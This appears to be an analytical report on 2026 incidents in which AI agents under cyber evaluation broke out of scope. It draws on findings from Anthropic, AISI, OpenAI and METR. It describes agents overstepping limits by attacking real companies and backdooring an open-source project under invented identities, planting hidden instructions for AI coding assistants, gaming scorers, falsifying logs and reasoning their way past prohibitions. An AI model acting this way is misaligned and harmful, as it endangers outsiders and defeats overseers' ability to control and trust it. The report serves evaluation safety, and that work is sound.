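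The research model did at least investigate, spending about 50,000 tokens on whether the internet was real. But its conclusion was biased, because it judged 31% of the evidence to be real while a separate copy judged 66% to be. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that this model, its most recent, had stopped on its own. The replays weaken that argument, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of them. When Anthropic instead offered it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target.

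### The September replication

Replaying an old transcript can't show how a model would behave from the start, so Anthropic also built a new test. An AI auditor simulates a realistic internet and gives the model a CTF task that it can solve only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

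| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Anthropic reports 150 runs but does not say whether that is the number per model or the total for all eight. Even if it is the total, or about 19 runs per model, the gap between Mythos 5 and its successor would be too large to attribute to chance. The difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 is too small to be meaningful under either reading.

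Anthropic presents the two newer models as an improvement, and they did score better than Mythos 5, but both scored worse than Opus 4.7. The results are therefore better evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that models are steadily improving. A low score doesn't guarantee safety either, since Opus 4.7 scored only 22% but attacked a real company in four runs and did serious harm.

The absolute rates probably overstate how often this behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the auditor actively tries to provoke it. In every harmful run, the model said that at least part of the situation was fake, and it was right. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people it met as bots or actors. A model that makes the same excuse on the real internet is dangerous, but a simulation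 can't show how often it would be wrong there, and this flaw is hard to remove from the test.

Anthropic now tests for this scenario before release. According to thezvi, its November system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on the tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries.

### Operational failure or alignment failure?

In July, Anthropic gave an operational diagnosis, saying that the models had arguably drawn a reasonable conclusion from false information. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. It described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment renamed these problems biased reasoning and recklessness, and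 used the replays as evidence for both.

The strongest evidence that the problem was operational is that separately trained models from three developers attacked outsiders from the same firm's environments. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that this is a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. Irregular thinks its incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, since most leading models could easily have exploited the website. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

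That argument explains how the attacks became possible, but the models also responded very differently to the same situation. When Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, most other models in 53 to 67%, and Opus 5 in every replay. The environment was identical each time, so the difference must come from the models. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours.

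Anthropic believes one of its training decisions probably also contributed to the model's behaviour. It had trained a version of Mythos 5 on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible, but released a version trained without them because staff found it more usable. The company now considers removing those tasks a mistake. When it later trained a copy on a wider set of such tasks, the copy's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

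It is less clear whether Mythos 5 knew that it was attacking real systems. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone in its reasoning. Tools for reading the model's internal activity picked up signs that the environment was real in 19% of the actions where its reasoning called it simulated. However, these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak. The charge of recklessness doesn't depend on whether the model knew, because a careful agent would have checked before publishing malware.

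Both diagnoses are therefore right about part of what happened. In July, Anthropic correctly identified the most reliable way to prevent a repeat, but it judged the models too favourably. Evaluators mostly can't retrain the models they test, so their practical lesson is still to close the network. Developers also need to fix the behaviour, because the same models will be used where internet access is intentional.

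Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results. In September it signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and transcripts. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on a different document, the company's August risk report, so it doesn't settle the matter.

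### What a prompt can do as a boundary

Anthropic's prompts set no limits on the search for the flag, though Irregular says its scenario gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target. Listing addresses gives a model a starting point but doesn't forbid it to search elsewhere. After 1,800 actions without success, a model has a strong reason to look further.

Anthropic now asks evaluators to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open, the claim becomes false, and an agent that believes it may treat whatever it finds as simulated. An instruction would still apply, and the agent could infer from the working connection that something had gone wrong.

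Stating the scope affects behaviour, but the effect fades quickly. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, in 55% when one turn came between them, and in 40% when three did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so an instruction given only at the start would have been far back in the transcript by the time the model published the package.

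An early warning may still work better than these figures suggest, because it comes before the agent has committed to a plan. In Anthropic's October study of the separate AISI incident, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), adding a warning about harm to real people to Mythos 5's notes before the attack began cut the rate at which it attacked from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, explicit evidence that the targets were real raised the rate at which it stopped only from 2% to 5%.

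An evaluator could have the harness repeat the scope at every turn, which would take little effort and keep the reminder recent. But even a reminder that works 90% of the time would leave many failures over repeated runs, and the model may interpret the wording in a way that permits what it was meant to rule out. AISI's agents went beyond the test even though the prompt named several systems as out of scope. A prompt should describe the scope accurately and offer a way to give up, but something outside the model has to enforce the scope.

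### Checking names and connections before a run

Internet standards reserve a few domain endings, including .test, .example and .invalid, so that nobody can register a public domain under them. An evaluator can therefore put the fictional target at pixelmill.test without the risk that a real organisation owns that address. However, these endings make the exercise less realistic, because a capable model will probably infer from them that it is in a test.

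A reserved address also doesn't protect a real company with the same name. Opus 4.7 looked for anything else belonging to its fictional target, and a search for the company's name could have led it to the real one whatever address the simulated site used. The evaluator therefore needs an invented name that doesn't closely match any real company's, even a small one's. Another option is to register an ordinary-looking domain and keep control of it. An agent that got onto the internet would then find the evaluator's own server at that address, and the server could raise an alarm. The evaluator can similarly reserve the name of an invented software package by putting a harmless placeholder on the public registry.

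Evaluators also need to recheck names because someone may register a matching domain after they design the test. Irregular now plans to repeat the check before each run.

Connection checks have to cover more than the agent's own sandbox. Opus 4.7's container had direct internet access, which a simple test from inside it should have revealed. But Mythos 5 got out with credentials it found in the task, and the research model and Opus 4.6 got out through the target machines. To check the agent's transitive reach, the evaluator should try to reach outside addresses from every machine the agent might take over, using every credential the task provides. The most obvious machines to check are the targets the agent is supposed to compromise.

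The evaluator also has to confirm that the target works and will stay up long enough. Anthropic's runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, but the research model's target was set to last only 24 hours. Opus 4.6 broke its own target during the run, which an advance check wouldn't have prevented, so the harness should keep testing the target and end the task if it disappears. Repeating the connection test would catch a path that opens after the run has started. Neither test would find a route like the one through Artifactory in July, which didn't exist until the agents exploited an unknown flaw.

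## Granting internet access for realism

Name checks and connection tests guard against unintended internet access. In July 2026, AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access to test them with the resources a capable human attacker would have. Some of the agents used the internet to attack and deceive people outside the test.

Real attackers use the internet, so a test that withholds it may make a model look less dangerous than it is. Developers and governments use test results to choose safeguards, so underestimating a dangerous model may leave it with weak ones. These reasons show that agents need the live internet only if nothing safer would give them the same help.

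### Testing the realism argument

Real attackers use the internet to read documentation, download tools, rent servers, research their victims and deceive people. But an evaluator can allow some of these activities without allowing the rest. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, but it gave them access to the whole internet.

In principle, an offline test may also understate the danger. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, an agent that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that much. Failure is much weaker evidence of what an agent can't do, because it might have succeeded with a manual that the evaluator left out. Switching off a model's safeguards doesn't solve this problem, since it removes only one of several reasons for a low score.

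Testing without internet access may understate the strongest models' capabilities very little. GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect record on Zero Energy with the internet off, so access couldn't have improved it. Evaluators can also get more out of a model in safer ways, such as giving it a bigger token budget, which costs money but endangers nobody outside the test. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on its 32-step corporate intrusion, performance kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

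The same article reports that AISI's ranges had no active defenders or security tools, so a test without internet access can still overstate the danger. Live access can also inflate a score. The Decoder reports that in a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was facing and decrypted the answer key. In the Pixelmill example, an agent with a search engine might find a published exploit. A real attacker could do the same for an old flaw, but the evaluator would learn little about the agent's ability to exploit a new one.

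A score that is too low does the most harm when it falls just short of the level that would trigger stricter safeguards. OpenAI already rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so a slightly higher score would have changed little. For a weaker model near the threshold, the developer can compensate for testing without internet access by adopting the stricter safeguards early. Some models would then be restricted unnecessarily, but that would burden the developer and its customers, whereas an agent that misuses a live connection harms strangers.

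### What an evaluator can supply offline

| What the agent gets from the internet | Offline substitute | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and descriptions of known flaws | A stored copy of selected web pages | Recent pages, and any that nobody thought to store |
| Tools and packages | Preloaded software or a read-only mirror | The occasional unexpected tool |
| Machines to attack | Real software installed on an isolated range | The size and variety of real networks |
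| Servers and accounts from which to attack | Simulated providers inside the range | Real providers' defences, such as checks against automated sign-ups |
| People to deceive | Volunteers, or characters played by an AI model | The reactions of people who suspect nothing |

An exploit-finding task like Pixelmill mostly needs documentation, tools and machines. The agent can test its exploit against a real copy of the program and get the same result it would get elsewhere.

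Simulated providers take more work, because the evaluator has to anticipate which services an agent will want. People are the hardest to replace. Volunteers know they are taking part in something, and an AI character may be easier or harder to fool than a human. But using people on the live internet as test subjects isn't acceptable either, because they haven't agreed to take part.

### AISI's July evaluation

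The evaluation compared an existing cyber range with a new, harder one. AISI tested seven models over 122 runs, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off for the models that had them. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out, but no technical control separated the agents from the public internet. Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had no network restrictions and, given that the classifiers were also off, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising". AISI says these settings were common practice in the field.

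Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent chose its target after searching the internet for anything connected with the exercise. It found a repository whose name happened to match a keyword from the range's theme, which led it to a second developer, whose email domain happened to match an entry in a record of network lookups.

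The agent planned a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victim through software the victim gets from someone else. It expected a machine inside the range to install the compromised program. To get its code accepted, it contacted the project's maintainers under invented identities and used a second account to vouch for its own work. It also left hidden instructions for AI coding assistants.

A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access. AISI found no real-world harm, but it says several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant. Limiting outgoing connections to approved download sites would have kept the agent from contacting any of these people.

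In the run involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, the agent targeted a machine in the range, which was in scope, but took an out-of-scope route to reach it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent opened accounts with six outside network providers and used such services to put attack software on the public internet. Simulated providers would have let it try the same attack without involving real companies.

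### How much the rates can show

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI doesn't present these figures as a comparison between models, and The Hacker News points out that the technical report doesn't establish that test conditions matched. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 2% of the time if conditions had matched and the runs had been independent, but the runs weren't independent. One Mythos 5 agent deliberately published its GitHub login details for other agents on the same test, and later agents found and used what it had left. The nine affected runs may therefore represent fewer than nine separate decisions to go outside the scope.

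The sample is also too small to estimate rates precisely. Even if the runs had been independent, 9 in 43 would be consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 35%, and 1 in 35 with a rate of under 1% to about 15%. The other five models' clean records are weak evidence that they are safer. If each had about nine runs, a model that misbehaved 10% of the time would still have had a 39% chance of a clean record.

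The number of actions is even less useful than the number of runs. According to a reader's summary of the technical report on Schneier's blog, seven of the 19 actions occurred in the supply-chain run alone. The reader also notes that Mythos 5 didn't capture the flag in any run with unsanctioned actions, so the open connection caused trouble in those runs without producing a success to measure. Internet access may have helped in other runs, but the evaluation compared two ranges rather than the same range with and without access, so it can't show how much access helped.

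### Why AISI thinks it happened

AISI attributes much of what happened to the agents' persistence in trying to solve the task. In some runs on the harder range, the prompt contained instructions meant for the easier one, which led the agent to believe wrongly that no solution existed within the scope. The system prompt also included the advice "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work", according to the summary on Schneier's blog. An agent that believed the intended route was closed could therefore follow the advice to keep trying by turning to the internet. AISI cautions that the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope in some runs with the correct instructions.

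After reading the prompt, which AISI published, Schneier concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. AISI partly agrees, acknowledging in its technical report that nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering or to take care around real people (quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). AISI hadn't thought such instructions necessary for models whose developers had already trained them to behave well.

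AISI also admits that it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The case for access gets weaker as models get stronger, because a stronger model can do more harm with a live connection and is more likely to score high enough offline to trigger strict safeguards. Evaluators therefore need to reconsider access for each new model, even if the range hasn't changed, along with decisions about tools and network settings that seemed harmless with older models.

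### The October analysis of Mythos 5

On October 23, AISI published a closer study of the supply-chain run, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). A long run exceeds the amount of text a model can work with at once, so the harness has the model summarise its work from time to time and continue from the summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They corrected words such as "persona", which had wrongly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

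They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with an AI model simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer. When asked after about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs.

When the researchers also added a section saying DO NOT ATTACK, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. They found this concerning, with good reason, since an agent that ignores a direct prohibition 12% of the time is unsafe on the open internet. But in the other 22 runs the model obeyed the order, even though it ignored a great deal of evidence about who its target was. This supports AISI's suggestion that clearer instructions might have prevented the incident.

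Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that it accepted whatever conclusion let it continue the task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave more invalid reasons than any other model tested, and all of them favoured the answer that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers keep such a file. In 34% of answers, the model argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which supports its conclusion only if attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

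The researchers suspect that training rewarded conclusions that help a model finish its task, whether or not they are true. They had no access to the details of the training, so this remains a hypothesis. They also relied heavily on the model's own reasoning and answers, which may not reveal why it acted as it did.

Other models behaved this way less often or not at all. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. AISI built 100 new simulated scenarios in which an agent had already failed at a cyber task and could turn to an outsider's software. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

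The models also differed in why they held back. Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and several others mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. So despite its perfect score, GPT-5.5 might attack if an evaluator gave it a connection with fewer obstacles.

### AISI and Anthropic withdraw access

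In August, AISI planned to keep internet access available for cyber ranges where staff could justify it. On October 1, it published an update on its evaluation security, and Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI has decided to run future evaluations without internet access. The December runs on Zero Energy followed that policy.

Anthropic reviewed its own use of live websites, and many of the cases in its October 9 report came from ordinary tasks rather than cyber-capability evaluations. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, while working through example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't cover submitting forms, and no technical control blocked the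 submission. The police flagged the tip as spam, and Anthropic didn't find it for more than two months.

In another evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server, and used it to take control of the machine and finish its calculations. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, and much less serious than that of its earlier cyber incidents. But they suggest that live access can be dangerous even when the evaluator doesn't ask for an attack. Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task, as AISI's did.

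Anthropic had already cut off live internet access for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. It then extended the cutoff to all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. In testing, Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases. The company already knew what those cases looked like, so this was a fairly easy test, and passing it shouldn't be enough to restore access.

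OpenAI promised in August to review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would make sense to assess both kinds of request together, because lowering the safeguards removes a protection that the evaluator may be relying on when it allows internet access.

### What measurement loses

How much an evaluation loses by running offline depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Public benchmarks of web search use the live internet by default, as Search Engine Journal notes, so a developer that moves them offline can't compare its scores directly with other companies'. A stored copy of the web also makes the task easier or harder depending on which pages it contains. An exploit-finding test loses much less, because its target is a program the evaluator can install anywhere.

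Removing internet access also makes AISI's new results somewhat harder to compare with its earlier cyber tests, where access was standard. If a new model does worse on an old range, the missing connection may be the cause. AISI could check this by running an older model offline on the same range and comparing the result with that model's earlier score. This would take some computing time, but it would also measure how much internet access helps, which the July evaluation couldn't do.

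A more serious loss is that offline tests may miss behaviour nobody thought to look for. AISI says July was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. In a sealed range with no people, the agent would have had nobody to deceive. AISI has since reproduced much of the behaviour in simulation, but by then it knew what to simulate. Even so, evaluators can't reasonably expose strangers to attack in the hope of discovering unexpected behaviour, and a range with simulated people and services could still reveal at least some of it.

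Models also detect simulations, as they did in Anthropic's September test. In 89% of runs across AISI's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Newer Anthropic models more often suspected that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of these models' better behaviour comes from better alignment.

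Realism matters most for tests of what a model will choose to do, because a model that suspects an alignment test may behave unusually well. Suspicion is a smaller problem for tests of what a model can do, as long as the model still tries its best, because a working exploit against real software proves skill whatever the model believes. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that everything is simulated. Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated.

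## Why agents leave the set task, and what that does to the score

Most of the agents that went out of bounds in 2026 were trying to get credit for a task. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets credit in a way the test's designers did not intend. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* calls much the same thing cheating, without implying that the model meant to deceive anyone.

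An agent can hack its reward without leaving its sandbox, so reward hacking isn't always a containment failure. But an agent that can't find a shortcut inside the sandbox has a reason to look for one outside it.

### Ingenuity or cheating?

Exploitation means making a program do something its designers never intended, so an exploit-finding test has to reward unexpected routes. In the Pixelmill example, the agent could get the flag in several ways:

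| How the agent gets the flag | Skill it shows | Reward hacking? | Containment failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the named flaw in a way nobody expected | The skill under test | No | No |
| Uses a different flaw in Pixelmill | Exploitation, though perhaps of an easier flaw | Yes, if the rules require the named flaw | No |
| Works out how the evaluator generates flags | None at exploiting Pixelmill | Yes | No |
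| Steals a working exploit from another company | Exploitation of a system outside the test | Yes | Yes |

Wang and colleagues found that agents often came across a more powerful flaw near the one they were studying and switched to it. Less often, an agent decided that the named flaw was useless and searched the program for new ones. The researchers regard this as an important sign of capability, but they don't count it as success because they want to compare models on the same flaw. Excluding these exploits changes the results a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 captured twice as many flags as Gemini 3.1 Pro (36 against 18), but the two were almost level when only exploits of the intended flaw counted (15 against 12).

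A company that runs Pixelmill would probably care more about the flags, since a real attacker can use any flaw that works. An evaluator can serve both purposes by setting the rules in advance and reporting exploits of other flaws separately. OpenAI has a similar difficulty in training, because it sometimes wants a model to find a shortcut.

### Unsolvable tasks

ExploitGym uses real flaws, some of which may only let an attacker crash a program. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports the benchmark authors' estimate that 60 to 70% of the tasks are solvable with standard defences off. In OpenAI's own results, no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

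To compare the two groups, divide each group's share of the discussed tasks by the number of tasks in the group:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. Because OpenAI rounded the 93%, the true ratio could be between about 44 and 51.

The figure counts tasks, and several agents may have worked on each one, so it doesn't show that an unsolvable task makes an agent 47 times as likely to misbehave. An agent that solves its task also stops, while a stuck agent keeps running and has more time to find the board. Still, the ratio is so large that unsolved tasks were clearly a major part of the problem.

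More than 198 tasks may have no intended solution. The authors' estimate implies roughly 270 to 360. METR understands that OpenAI did not check whether agents had used the intended flaw, so some of the 700 "solved" tasks may have been solved through a different flaw. Alternatively, newer models may have solved tasks that the authors thought impossible.

The agent that started the main message board had one of these tasks. After hours of work, it concluded that its assigned bug could not reveal the flag because the program discards the output that the bug affects. It then asked other agents for ideas. AISI describes a similar case in which it accidentally misconfigured a task, making it unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded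 against a less secure system.

OpenAI gave its agents different budgets of reasoning tokens, some far larger than customers can get, and found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the board. Raising the budget to get more out of a model is therefore safe only if the isolation holds.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI looked in the agents' training for the reason they left the set task and found that the models had earned rewards for similar conduct.

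In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a weakness in the setup, got access to the hidden library and copied it into its answer. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no function for setting one. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the time. Both agents received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

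OpenAI reports that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model that drove the July attack. It also reports that, during a training run behind that model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. These findings come from a retrospective review of the models' reasoning, and OpenAI's graph of the probing covers only part of a run. Models also become more capable during training, which might explain some of the increase.

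AISI's results suggest that capability isn't the main cause of cheating. All five models in its study tried to cheat on some cyber tasks, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, though five models are too few to rule out a modest effect. It concludes that the details of training matter a great deal.

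OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks but trains at too large a scale to ensure that every one is solvable. An evaluator that receives a finished model can't undo what the model has learned, and should expect it to explore its environment when a task is broken.

### The assessment by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' conduct. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

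OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions with the investigators, and could redact non-public information. The assessment didn't cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how the behaviour arose in training, so it doesn't confirm OpenAI's account of either. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

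There were so many transcripts that the investigators couldn't read most of them and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol instead, the same model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found errors in the model's work and can't rule out that it misled them.

METR agrees with OpenAI that impossible tasks led the agents to cheat, but gives a different reason for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". According to METR, the agents had already worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, in an estimated four hours or less, and could produce the flag for any task without attacking the target. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to reject any flag they hadn't earned. The main reason for the attack was to learn how to trick the scorer, according to a statement by METR and Redwood quoted in *OpenAI, independent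 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

The two accounts overlap more than this suggests. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely.

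The agents attacked Hugging Face to get past a check that, if METR is right, OpenAI wasn't running. Agents that knew this might have submitted their manufactured flags without leaving the network. That would have spared Hugging Face, but it could have given OpenAI a meaningless near-perfect score. Keeping the answers secret would not have solved either problem, because the agents no longer needed them. The evaluator also has to make flags unpredictable, for example by generating each one from a new random secret.

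The reports are also hard to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI says the attempts it observed to falsify records of the agents' actions did not affect the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified command results in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave it, or about 7%. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the transcripts METR received. All the falsified results METR found were small, obvious tests, but it may have missed subtler ones.

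### Solvability checks, stated limits and stopping rules

The most reliable way to check that a task can be solved is with a working exploit, written by a person or an earlier model and tested on the exact target the agent will face. Some of ExploitGym's kernel tasks come from a Google programme whose entrants had already submitted working exploits. Most tasks have no such proof, because writing an exploit is as hard as solving the task. An evaluator that kept only proven tasks would also lose the ones that could show a new model outperforming everything before it.

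One compromise is to run tasks proven solvable in the ordinary test and the rest in a separate test with stricter isolation and smaller budgets. If OpenAI had left out the 198 unsolved tasks, the board would have lost 93% of the tasks it discussed. The other 7% could still have caused trouble, and a task proven solvable can break during a run. Turning on standard defences also makes more tasks impossible, so the evaluator would need to check solvability again for each configuration.

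Stated limits help only if they cover the right behavior. The July agents knew they had to use the named flaw, and they went to great lengths to hide that they hadn't. A rule about which exploits earn credit gives a stuck agent a reason to disguise its method. A separate rule about which systems it may touch would at least address the harm to outsiders.

Agents can break an explicit prohibition even under surveillance, as *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (2025) reports. In the paper's test, seven models each took a quiz 25 times and could cheat by, for example, editing the program that ran it.

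A stopping rule gives the agent an acceptable way to fail. METR found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered telling a human about the misconduct it had seen, and none of those agents did. One reasoned that it had no user to notify. A command for reporting a broken task would have given such agents a way to notify someone, and Anthropic's research model reliably used a similar command when it had one.

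Agents may give up on tasks they could have solved. In the ExploitGym study, Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was unexploitable. It spent an average of 14 minutes per task and solved 7, while the older Opus 4.6 spent 67 minutes and solved 15. A strict time limit can also leave solvable tasks unsolved. When the researchers allowed Mythos Preview six hours, it was still solving new tasks well after two.

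An evaluator can include tasks it knows to be solvable and count how often the agent wrongly calls them impossible. It should not penalize a report of impossibility, but it should not count one as a pass either, or agents could earn credit by declaring every task broken. For tasks nobody has solved, the evaluator can start with a short limit and extend it only for agents that are making progress on the target.

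### Does a safer prompt change what the test measures?

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI cut attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure to under 1% of the baseline by replacing its light, generic research prompts with the harness and system prompt of Codex, its commercial coding product. The Codex prompt encourages a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

That improvement would take very little effort, but an evaluator who wants an upper bound on skill has reason to hesitate. A model told to prevent harm may hold back on the exploit itself, and its score would then reflect caution as well as ability. The harness could also raise the score, because a polished commercial tool may help the model work better than a plain research one. OpenAI changed the instruction and the harness together and reported the effect on misconduct, but not on the number of tasks solved.

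GPT-5.5 solved its 120 ExploitGym tasks in the command-line version of Codex, which is some evidence that the commercial harness doesn't severely limit a model. But Wang and colleagues' version and instructions may have differed from OpenAI's, so this result doesn't establish the effect of the safer prompt.

To find out whether the safer prompt suppresses skill, the evaluator could run the same model with each prompt on proven tasks in a sealed environment, counting only exploits of the intended flaw. The ordinary score wouldn't be enough, because it can also drop when a model cheats less and gets fewer undeserved passes. If the counts match, there is no reason to use the riskier plain prompt. If the safer prompt lowers the count, the evaluator can still use it for most runs and do a small number with the plain prompt, under the strictest isolation, to estimate the difference.

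### What stolen answers do to a score

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 exploit tasks and it passes 40. A review then finds that 15 of the passes relied on stolen exploits. The evaluator could treat those runs in three ways:

| Treatment of the 15 contaminated runs | Result |
|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Remove them | 25 of 85 (29%) |
| Count them as failures | 25 of 100 (25%) |

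Removing the runs gives a score of 29%, which is probably too high, because agents tend to cheat on tasks they can't otherwise solve. The 85 tasks that remain are therefore probably easier than the original 100. Counting the runs as failures gives 25%, which may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had kept trying. The best correction is to repeat the 15 tasks in an environment where the agent can't reach the stolen exploits. Until then, the evaluator knows only that the honest score is between 25% and 40%. If the developer's stricter safeguards start at 35%, the evaluator can't yet tell whether the model needs them.

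In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

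| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

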